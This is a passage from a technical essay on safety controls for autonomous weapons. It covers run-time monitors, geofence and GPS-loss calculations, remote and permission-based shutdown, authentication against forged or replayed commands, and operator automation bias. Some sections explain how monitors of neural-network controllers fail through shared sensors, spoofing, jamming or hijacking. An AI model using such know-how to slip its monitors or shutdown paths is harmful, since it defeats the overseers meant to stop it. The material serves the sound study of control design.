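Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup controller before use. Some verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly in advance, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, while others assume nothing about the backup and check its plans during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Its software accepts a command from the complex controller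 only if a safe plan would still be available afterwards, and otherwise follows the last plan that passed this check. In one case study, groups of F-16s under neural-network control avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such a guarantee requires a good model of how aircraft move, and engineers have no comparable model of what makes an object a lawful target.

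An attack drone can have a simpler backup than an airliner because withholding an attack is much simpler than flying an aircraft. The drone still needs a dependable autopilot, but the part that prevents an unintended engagement may only have to block the attack.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

The standards body ASTM turned these ideas into rules for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and later revised them. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, calls the method run-time assurance. It lets a manufacturer use software that it cannot certify by the usual aviation methods, provided that trusted parts keep the aircraft's behaviour within bounds. Those parts work in five steps.

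1. Check the data. An input manager rejects or marks readings that are out of range, tests whether independent measurements are consistent, and reports how accurate and how old the data are.
2. Compare. A safety monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex software's output or both with a trigger threshold.
3. Choose a response. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. Where several monitors give conflicting recommendations, an arbitrator picks one.
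4. Switch. The switch ensures that exactly one source is in control at any time.
5. Recover. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within its bounds and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold. The monitor may then return control to the complex software.

The threshold lies inside the outer bounds, which leaves the aircraft room to recover. The safeguard has worked if the aircraft crosses the threshold and then returns, or remains safely under the recovery function, and has failed if the aircraft crosses an outer bound.

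Run-time assurance protects an aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM requires designers to identify those conditions and use the system only within them. Under the same rule, a weapon that checks its position by matching buildings to a map could not be used over the open sea, even if it could fly well there.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts must also meet the assurance level that the complex software's job would demand. This is practical mainly because they are small. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed main system.

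### Six triggers and four states

A monitor can enforce some limits without examining the complex software. Nagarajan and colleagues include flight time and area of operation among these limits, and describe a German study of a cargo drone that ends its flight if it breaches its geofence, so that it does not fly over a populated area. An autonomous weapon needs more triggers because it can also misidentify a target. The table shows one reasonable arrangement for an attack drone.

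| Trigger | What the monitor checks | Response | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor conflict | Whether readings of the same quantity agree | Degraded; hold fire if the conflict concerns the target | Yes, once the sensors have agreed for a set time |
| Position uncertainty | Possible error against distance to the boundary | Degraded, then hold fire, then stop | Yes, until stop |
| Classifier abstention | Whether the evidence for the target is strong enough | Hold fire | Yes, on new evidence |
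| Elapsed time | Clock against a limit set before launch | Stop | No |
| Leaving the permitted area | Estimated position against the boundary | Stop | No |
| Hardware fault | Self-tests, power supply and regular signals from each part | Degraded if a working backup exists, otherwise stop | Only if the part passes a full test |

In the normal state, the weapon may attack within its orders. In the degraded state it continues with fewer sensors or less accuracy, under tighter limits. In hold fire it can fly and search but not attack. In stop it abandons the mission for good, by whatever means its designers have provided. The possible transitions are:

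normal ⇄ degraded ⇄ hold fire → stop

A serious fault can also take the weapon directly from normal to hold fire, or from any state to stop. Only an operator or technician who has recovered the weapon should be able to release it from stop. If the weapon's estimated position is outside its boundary, either the weapon has strayed or the estimate is wrong, so it should stay stopped even if the estimate later moves back inside.

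ASTM tells designers to prevent chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Designers usually do this by making a cautious state harder to leave than to enter. A weapon might hold fire as soon as two sensors conflict but resume only after they have agreed for 30 seconds.

Trying to recover from a sensor failure can also make things worse. In December 2020 an American F-16 over Michigan lost GPS but still had an inertial unit, which is enough for safe flight. The pilot switched the unit off to realign it in the air. One manual warned that this was impossible without GPS, but the realignment checklist available in the cockpit left the warning out. Flying at night in cloud, with less flight data on the displays, the pilot became disoriented, crashed and died. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) gives the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation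 as the cause, and the pilot's fixation and the loss of GPS as contributing factors. An automatic restart routine could similarly shut off a sensor that still works, so a weapon should never reset its last working sensor in flight.

### Losing GPS near a boundary

Suppose a drone loses GPS while circling 500 metres inside its geofence at the nearest point. Its typical position error at that moment is 10 metres. It cruises at 180 kilometres an hour and needs a reserve of 100 metres, or two seconds of flight, to detect a problem and cancel an attack. Its designers use a safety factor of 3, so the drone must stop when

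3 × typical error + 100 metres = 500 metres

The typical error can therefore grow to 133 metres. The initial error accounts for 10 metres, which leaves 123 metres for drift. According to the U.S. Air Force, a properly aligned F-16 inertial unit drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour, or about 25 metres a minute, so a drone with that unit must stop after five minutes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the drone has by then drifted more than three times the typical error towards the boundary is about one in 700.

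Before that, the weapon should start no new attacks that it might have to break off. It enters the degraded state when GPS fails. If it is set to hold fire once uncertainty has used up half of the available 400 metres, it does so about two and a quarter minutes after the GPS failure and stops five minutes after the failure.

The time available depends heavily on what replaces GPS. The table uses the navigation drift formulas and test results given earlier and treats each figure as a typical error.

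| Position source after GPS is lost | Growth of the error | Time until stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit as in the F-16 | 25 m a minute | 5 min |
| Cheap inertial unit, accelerometer bias of 0.001 g | 18 m in the first minute, then faster | 2 min 40 s |
| The same, with a gyroscope bias of 10 degrees an hour | 35 m in the first minute, then faster still | 1 min 40 s |
| Camera odometry, error of 0.5% of distance flown | 15 m a minute | 8 min |
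| Map matching, accurate to 40 m | None | No limit while matching works |

These times are approximate, partly because the drift of a good inertial unit varies from minute to minute. They also assume that the drone only has to cancel an attack. If it has to turn away from the boundary, it needs more room. At 180 kilometres an hour and a bank of 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 255 metres, and reserving that distance cuts the five minutes to three.

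The drone can gain much more time by flying inwards as soon as it loses GPS. If it can reach a point five kilometres from every boundary, it could continue for about 65 minutes after the loss with the F-16's inertial unit. Flying to the middle of the area is therefore a sensible first action in the degraded state, if the drone's heading is still reliable.

The calculation depends on an accurate starting position. If slowly growing false GPS signals had already moved the drone 300 metres towards the boundary, it would actually have been only 200 metres inside. After the 100-metre reserve, that would leave 100 metres for drift, which is less than the typical error at five minutes. The monitor should therefore start from the last position that an independent source confirmed, and use a drift rate measured in advance rather than the navigation filter's error estimate.

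### A monitor that overrules fighter pilots

The best operational evidence that a monitor can take control safely comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters. It prevents a working aircraft from hitting the ground when its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In ASTM's terms, the pilot is the complex controller. The system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict collisions. If one is imminent, it rolls the wings level at the last moment, pulls up at five g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

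Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because that page is older. Counting saves is also partly a matter of judgement. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three incidents involving F-22s, which have a different version of the system, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over before a crash.

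*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. To meet the second rule, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers measured the time between that moment and the last moment a pull-up would still clear the ground, and called it the nuisance budget. If the system acts within that interval, pilots do not regard it as interference. Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground.

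The tests suggest that this worked. Over more than 141 flight hours, the system carried out more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and a participant reported no nuisance activations on the final flight. The 15 test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Their trust matters because pilots can switch the system off. But the number of saves doesn't measure how often Auto GCAS has activated needlessly in service.

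A ground collision avoidance system can prevent most collisions and still raise many false alarms. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) found that a version for light aircraft prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But on records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated needlessly on over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports, because it often failed to allow for the deliberate descent of a landing aircraft. A loitering munition's final dive poses the same difficulty for a monitor that checks height and speed.

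Auto GCAS is better evidence for a geofence monitor than for one that checks targets, because terrain is fixed and mapped and a collision with the ground is easy to define. A monitor that has to prevent attacks on the wrong vehicle has no comparable map to check against.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter monitor catches more failures but causes more needless stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous fault occurs on one mission in 100. A lenient threshold catches 80 per cent of the faults and stops 1 per cent of the healthy missions. A strict threshold catches 98 per cent and stops 10 per cent. Over 10,000 missions, the lenient threshold would miss 20 faults and stop 99 healthy missions, while the strict threshold would miss 2 faults and stop 990 healthy missions.

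| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | Needless stops | Share of stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |

The strict threshold catches 18 more faults but causes 891 more needless stops, or about 50 for each extra fault caught. It is worth using if a missed fault does more than 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, which is plausible for an attack drone but much less so for a ship's gun. Crews who see ten needless stops for every justified one (last column) will also be tempted to disable the monitor.

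Separate states for holding fire and stopping ease the trade-off. Holding fire is reversible and has minor consequences, so the monitor can order it on weaker evidence of a fault. A stop may destroy the weapon, so the monitor should require stronger evidence before ordering one, unless the weapon has reached a fixed limit of time or area.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while more accurate prediction can reduce both. Edwards Air Force Base reports that from 2010 engineers adjusted Auto GCAS's trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to widen its protection and make nuisance activations less likely. Similarly, a better backup for GPS allows a geofenced drone to stay longer without reducing its safety factor.

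### When the monitor relies on the same sensors

Even a perfectly programmed monitor cannot detect a false position if it relies on the same spoofed GPS receiver as the controller. Hall writes that autonomous systems lack "a general frame of reference against which to measure faulty data". ASTM's input manager provides part of that reference by comparing measurements, but it cannot detect an error that makes them all wrong in a consistent way.

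A monitor can also share a power supply with the equipment it backs up. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Within another 30 seconds it lost both its inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the horizon, and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The electrical failure made the pilot more likely to become disoriented and also disabled the system that protects a disoriented pilot.

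Seven months later, another F-16 from the same base lost its combined GPS and inertial unit in cloud. *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) reports that the standby attitude indicator showed a climb while the airspeed and altitude instruments showed a descent. The pilot ejected safely. The standby indicator had already given faulty readings earlier in the flight, so a routine comparison with the main system could have exposed the problem while the main system still worked. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures in the safety components as well.

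The standard suggests using several monitors with different methods and inputs. In a weapon, that would mean at least a separate power supply, a separate clock and one position estimate that GPS never corrects. The clock is the cheapest and perhaps the most valuable, since a time limit still works when every position sensor has failed. An attack drone can also require continuous permission from the monitor to attack, so that if the monitor loses power or data, permission lapses and the drone holds fire.

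### Monitoring a neural network

Manufacturers hope to use the same architecture to make learned software acceptable. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding a learned component with monitors and a safe alternative, so that any remaining unexpected behavior cannot endanger the system. This works if a simple rule can identify an unsafe output. A monitor can compare an autopilot's bank angle with a limit, but there is no such limit for the label "tank". A second neural network could check the label, but it would be about as hard to verify as the first.

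Researchers have found a way around part of this problem for self-driving cars. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites, uses a conventional lidar algorithm, whose limits engineers can work out in advance, to check whether a neural network has missed an obstacle. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because a car should avoid hitting anything solid, but a weapon's monitor would have to identify what it detects.

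*Certified Control* describes an approach that may transfer better, because checking evidence is easier than finding it. The complex software must submit evidence that each proposed action is safe, such as selected lidar points showing that the road ahead is clear. A small monitor checks the evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. Before an attack, a weapon's classifier could likewise have to submit the object's measured length, height and speed, together with a recent position confirmed by a second source. The monitor would compare each item with limits set before launch. It would reject a bus labelled as a tank, but would still accept an M113 ambulance labelled as an armoured carrier.

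## Remote shutdown: the operator, the link and the time available

An operator who sees the red cross on an M113 ambulance can stop an attack that the weapon's own monitor would allow. Remote shutdown, a stop ordered by a person over a communications link, can therefore catch errors that no fixed limit covers. But the operator has to notice the error, and the command has to reach the weapon and stop it before it does more harm.

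### How long a stop takes

A stop takes five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, decides to intervene and sends the command. The weapon then authenticates the command, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to send it, and acts on it. The harm continues until the last step is complete:

further harm = rate of harm × (notice + decide + send + authenticate + act)

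Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before anyone corrects it, and notes that the ammunition supply limits that harm. Correction time usually runs from the first wrong attack, because operators often see no sign of a fault before then. The table compares a slow weapon with a fast one, using invented figures.

| Step | Armed drone, one attack every ten minutes | Gun, 20 rounds a second |
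|---|---|---|
| Notice | 120 s | 2 s |
| Decide | 60 s | 1 s |
| Send | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Authenticate | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |
| Act | 1 s | 0.25 s |
| Total | 183 s | 3.5 s |
| Further harm | 0.3 attacks | 70 rounds |

The drone's operator will usually stop it before a second attack. The gun's operator completes the stop about 50 times faster, but the gun still fires another 70 rounds. Better electronics would hardly help, because halving the last three delays saves only five rounds. Limiting how far the gun can turn would help more, because the limit applies from the first round.

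The number of further attacks also grows with the number of weapons. If 50 drones share a software flaw and begin to fail together, they could carry out about 15 in the same three minutes.

### The South African anti-aircraft gun

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. One had a stoppage, which technicians repaired. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left, towards the other guns, and fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second.

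Press reports of the minister's account give different figures for the length of the burst. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. By any of these figures, the burst was over before the operator in the table would have sent a command.

A board of inquiry blamed the accident on a mechanical failure, and the crews had set their guns to manual that day. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection between a hand-operated selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The accident still became a common example of a robot out of control, partly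 because of early reports such as Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), which described a computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that mechanical end-stops would have kept the gun from swinging outside its permitted arc, and that they seemed not to have been in place. He was judging from the information then available, but the principle is sound. An end-stop works without anyone having to notice or decide anything, so it can keep a fast weapon within its arc before any remote command could take effect.

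### Command termination on test ranges

American missile and drone ranges have the most developed rules for stopping a vehicle by radio. The ranges use a flight termination system, a separate set of receivers, batteries and devices that ends the flight on command. The common standard is RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025).

No single failure may disable the termination system. It normally has two legs, each with its own receiver, power source, cables and connectors, and engineers mount them as far apart as possible. Passive parts such as an antenna may serve both legs. The terminate signal goes directly from the receiver to the devices that end the flight, and a failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not block it. A drone with an autopilot may instead carry one independent termination path and use its ordinary control link as a backup,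 as long as the backup cannot override the independent path. The Council considers exceptions for small vehicles with little room for duplicate parts, and many loitering munitions fit that description.

Engineers must be 95 per cent confident that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000, a reliability of 0.999. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successful stops in a row. The Council instead treats the requirement as met if the system complies with the standard's rules on design, component testing and checks before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction, and it covers only the equipment on board. US launch regulations have set the same goal for the ground equipment that sends the command. If the onboard and ground equipment each only just reach 0.999, the whole chain would work about 998 times in 1,000, not counting operator mistakes.

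Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and its effect. The Council also requires ranges to allow for delays in tracking, displays, transmission and the safety officer's reaction. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 12.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 250 metres if all the delays add up to five seconds.

The range's safety staff operate the switch, and the team testing the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval. An army could copy this by giving a second stop switch to someone who is not responsible for the mission's success, because an operator who has spent an hour looking for a target has a reason to let the attack go ahead.

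A working switch does not guarantee a safe moment to use it. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course soon after lift-off from French Guiana and nearly flew over the town of Kourou. By the time the safety officer realised how close to land it was, destroying it might have dropped debris on the town, so officials let it fly on. An armed drone over a city poses the same problem, which is a reason to cancel its attack rather than bring it down.

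Range officials also have advantages that an army at war lacks. They choose the flight area, clear people from it and place transmitters where the vehicle can receive them, and nobody is trying to jam the signal.

### Calling off an attack in flight

Under RCC 319, termination is irrevocable. A wave-off is a milder command that makes a loitering munition such as the Harop pull out of its dive and return to circling, so operators can order one even when they have only slight doubts about the attack.

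The time available to stop a munition depends on its dive. If it dives at 50 metres a second, needs 100 metres to pull out and responds one second after the operator presses the button, the operator must press it at least three seconds before impact, when the munition is still 150 metres from its target. The picture gets clearer as the munition approaches, but the operator has less time to act on it.

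Scharre retells a case from the Kosovo war that shows how little time an operator can have. On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E launched an AGM-130 at the reported position of a Serbian radar. A crew member steers this weapon using an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

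The officer thus took about nine of the 12 seconds to recognise the problem and decide, while watching a single weapon already under manual control. Someone supervising several munitions at once would probably need longer. A wave-off also depends on two links, one carrying video to the operator and one carrying the command to the munition. The Harpy sends its crew no picture, and Scharre doubts that anyone could recall one after launch.

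### A stop command or a continuing permission

With a stop command, the weapon may attack until it receives the command. The alternative is a permission signal, a short message that the operator's station sends repeatedly, and the weapon may attack only while these messages keep arriving. If the transmitter breaks or the operator's station is destroyed, a weapon that relies on a stop command can keep attacking, but one that relies on a permission signal stops.

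A strict permission rule causes false stops, because radio links lose messages even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that the station sends one message a second, that the link loses 10 per cent of them at random, and that the weapon stops after N misses in a row. A fatal run begins when one message arrives and the next N do not. With n messages and a loss rate q,

P(false stop) ≈ 1 − exp(−n(1 − q)qᴺ)

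For one hour, n is 3,600 and q is 0.1. With N = 3, the exponent is 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 3.24, so a false stop is almost certain.

| Misses in a row before stopping | Chance of a false stop in one hour | Time without permission before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 3 s |
| 4 | 28% | 4 s |
| 5 | 3% | 5 s |
| 6 | 0.3% | 6 s |

Once the chance of a false stop is small, each extra second of tolerance makes it roughly ten times smaller. A limit of five misses seems a good compromise for an hour's flight, but over nine hours the chance of a false stop rises to about 25 per cent, so a long-endurance weapon needs a limit of six or seven.

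The calculation assumes that each message is lost independently of the others, but a jammer or a hill between the weapon and its operator can block many messages in a row. A single ten-second blackout in an hour loses only 0.3 per cent of the messages, compared with 10 per cent in the example, but it always stops a weapon that tolerates five missed messages. For the weapon to keep operating through a five-minute blackout, N would have to be 300, and the weapon could then attack for five minutes without permission.

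Separate limits for holding fire and stopping, like those of the on-board monitor, ease this problem. A weapon could hold fire after five seconds without a valid message, resume when valid messages return, and abandon the mission only after several minutes without one.

Test ranges already use a form of permission signal. Under RCC 319, a vehicle may carry a fail-safe circuit that ends the flight if its receiver loses the command link for longer than a set time, based on the vehicle's performance. Engineers can connect two such receivers so that each blocks the other from ending the flight until both have lost the link. This prevents a false stop when one receiver fails, but jamming both will still end the flight. RCC 319 lets the vehicle's owner accept that risk as long as people and property remain protected.

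The strictest arrangement requires a new permission for every target. The American C-RAM guns, which protect bases against rockets, artillery and mortar shells, work this way. Software tracks the incoming round and blocks fire around friendly aircraft, but an operator must confirm each target and press a button before the gun engages it. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because one mistake cannot lead to a string of attacks unless the operator approves each one. The operators are also close enough to the guns to use a wired connection, which is much harder to jam than a radio link to a distant drone.

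### When the link goes silent

An enemy can use jamming to stop a weapon that shuts down when it loses the operator's signal, but nobody can recall a weapon that continues after losing it. Encryption does not prevent jamming of the operator's link, just as it does not prevent jamming of GPS.

Those who want the weapon to continue after losing contact argue that armies buy autonomous weapons largely because they expect jamming. A weapon that stops whenever it loses contact would be useless where they need it most, and one jammer could disable a whole swarm. Soldiers who rely on the weapon's protection can also die if it stops. Those who want it to stop argue that losing contact cuts off the only person who could notice an unforeseen mistake. The weapon also cannot reliably tell whether the silence comes from jamming or a broken antenna, or whether a commander is urgently trying to call off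 the attack after a ceasefire.

Whether a weapon should stop when it loses its link depends on how often it goes wrong. Suppose that jamming cuts the link on 300 of 1,000 missions, and that on one mission in 200 the weapon develops a fault that an operator would have caught. If the weapon stops when the link is cut, the army loses all 300 missions. If it continues, an average of 1.5 of the 300 will go wrong with nobody able to intervene. Stopping is then worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least 200 times as bad as a lost mission.

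But that assumes faults are no more common when the link is down. An enemy who jams the link will often jam GPS as well, so the weapon is most likely to lose track of its position when nobody can correct it. If one in 20 of the 300 jammed missions goes wrong, 15 are bad, and the ratio falls from 200 to 20. This common-cause failure considerably strengthens the case for stopping.

Scharre describes three rules for an unmanned vehicle that has lost contact.

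| Rule | What it may attack | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that an operator has already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that an operator has already approved | Limited, proportional lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Also new targets that it finds by itself | Lethal force |

Even the fail-safe rule allows some attacks to go ahead. It works best against fixed targets such as bridges. With anything that moves, the approval goes out of date, as with the tanks that scattered before the drone swarm arrived. An approval should therefore apply to a stated place and expire after a stated time.

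Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes be less risky for an army's own forces, but he doubts that attack drones often need one. Jamming rarely cuts off all communication. A capable army can still use jam-resistant radios, which have a short range and carry little data, so a crew in a nearby vehicle could approve targets from a still image. A stop or permission message requires even less data, but operators who have lost the picture may not know that they need to send a stop command.

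Another compromise is to have the weapon return home or fly to a safe waiting area. This suits a reusable drone better than a munition with a live warhead, whose route back may pass over friendly troops. If the same jamming has disabled GPS, the weapon needs its backup navigation to return home.

For an attack drone, it seems best to hold fire on new targets as soon as contact is lost, and to attack only approved targets whose approval has not expired. The case for continuing to fire is stronger for a ship's gun under missile attack. Its crew can also reach the gun and disable it even if communications are jammed. Scharre notes that the crews of supervised defensive weapons generally have wired controls and can disable the weapon by hand.

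### Two drones out of contact

A lost-link routine runs when operators have lost contact, so they cannot correct it if it fails. On 2 August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes after taking off from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its programming should have brought it back to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010), or made it circle, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). It did neither, and flew 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

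The Navy blamed a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the operators were out of contact for about 20 minutes, and the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital. They regained control by switching to another ground station, so at least part of the problem may have been on the ground. More than 1,000 hours of ordinary flights by the fleet had not exposed the fault. Testers can look for such faults by cutting the link under different conditions.

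The second case is a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone that a Russian fighter shot down over the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Most analysts concluded that the drone's operators had lost control and that the fighter destroyed it to keep it from the Ukrainians. Russia published no explanation, so the original fault could have been in the link, the autopilot or something else. If the drone had a remote shutdown, the shutdown apparently failed or did not destroy enough of the aircraft.

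Engadget reports that the US Air Force also had to shoot down one of its own Reaper drones, over Afghanistan in September 2009. Shooting down a stray drone requires no working link to it, but a suitable aircraft has to be close by. That may be feasible for one large drone but hardly for a swarm of small ones.

### Forged commands and supplier-held switches

An enemy could also exploit a remote switch by sending the weapon forged messages. To prevent this, the operator's station and the weapon share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and sends the two together. The weapon repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A random guess at a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

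Authentication alone does not prevent replay, in which an enemy records a genuine message and transmits it again later. A replayed stop command could end a new mission. A replayed permission is worse, because it could keep a weapon attacking after its operator had deliberately stopped sending permissions. Each message therefore carries a higher number than the one before, and the weapon rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last it accepted. A permission should also carry the time it was sent, so that an enemy cannot record one that never reached the weapon and use it later. The weapon should check that time against its own clock rather than GPS time, which false signals can shift.

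Strict checks can also lock out the rightful operator. If someone loads the wrong key, the weapon will reject a genuine stop command and carry on. This kind of preparation easily goes wrong, as it did in 2003 for a Patriot crew whose battery lacked the shared identification codes. A permission signal is safer after this mistake, because a weapon with the wrong key never receives valid permission and so never attacks.

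Hijacking is more serious than a false stop. Scharre cites two researchers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars. To hijack a remotely piloted drone, an enemy has to reproduce its controls, but Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that changing the high-level orders would be enough to hijack an autonomous weapon. The dedicated stop receiver should therefore only be able to withdraw permission, so that an enemy who broke into it could end a mission but not choose a new target. Commands that widen what the weapon may do should go through another channel with stricter checks.

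Scharre calls it a strange choice to remove the link altogether to prevent hacking, as some people suggest. Malicious software can still enter during maintenance, and without a link an army could not regain control of a weapon hacked before launch.

The stop command must not pass through the AI it is meant to stop, because the fault or attack that makes the AI dangerous could also prevent it from carrying out the command. Defense One similarly notes that software kill switches help only if the link works and the system still responds to commands.

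Buyers of foreign weapons also worry that the supplier has kept a kill switch of its own. In 2025 politicians in several European countries asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The American office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, and nobody has produced evidence of one. But the owners depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts, and it could gradually ground the aircraft by withholding them. Loitering munitions need fewer updates and spares, so for these weapons a hidden shutdown command is the more relevant concern.

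RCC 319 addresses that concern for test ranges. It prohibits hidden features and "backdoor" capabilities in termination software, and requires developers to document every feature and independent reviewers to check the code. A government buying weapons could demand the same, and also that it generate and hold the keys itself. It would still have to trust the supplier's chips, which are much harder to inspect than code.

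### Whether the operator intervenes

People cause the longest delays in the sum, and some operators never intervene. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, can lead an operator to let a faulty weapon continue. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks this bias as the chief danger when people and machines work together in the military. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system despite evidence that it works well, and it can lead an operator to shut down a sound weapon.

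*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

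Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well in practice. They followed a human slightly more often than an AI when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was supposedly still being tested.

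These figures measure reliance, only part of which is bias. Following correct advice is sensible, especially as participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The differences are also only a few percentage points, and participants' backgrounds explained very little of why some switched their answers and others did not. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that trained personnel would not differ much on such a task, but soldiers who practise identifying aircraft should at least start with more accurate answers.

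The task also differs from remote shutdown. Participants had to respond to a suggestion, whereas a supervisor has to notice an error unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long noticing takes. Its results do suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators rely on it more, because reliance peaked among people with limited knowledge. Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear weapons, expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. The results fit that view only for people well past the beginner's stage.

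The kind of experience an operator has probably matters as much as the amount. An operator who has watched a weapon work perfectly 500 times has learned mainly that intervening is unnecessary. Scharre wants training that makes operators exercise judgement and a culture that holds them responsible for the result. One way to do this is to insert faults into exercises without warning and record how long each crew takes to stop the weapon. Those records would also replace the guesses for noticing and deciding in the stop-time sum.

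## On-board shutdown: self-destruction, neutralisation and expiry

If no operator intervenes, the weapon's own monitor has to stop it. A trigger such as elapsed time or a crossed boundary determines when it stops, but designers must also choose what state it ends up in. A drone that has stopped attacking still carries explosives, and when it runs out of fuel it may come down where a farmer or an enemy engineer finds it.

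### The possible end states

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, legally defines three of the end states. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. A self-deactivating munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

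A drone or torpedo has further options because it moves. It can hold fire and keep going. It can disarm, which means returning the warhead to a state where it should not go off, usually in a way a crew can reverse. It can also land or sink.

| End state | Danger to bystanders | Danger to finders | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Low for now, but the weapon must still come down | None while it flies | Safe while it flies |
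| Disarm | Impact and burning fuel if it crashes | Explosive remains | Lost if an enemy recovers it |
| Land or sink | Depends on the place; usually low at sea | High on land unless the weapon disarms first | Lost on land, better in deep water |
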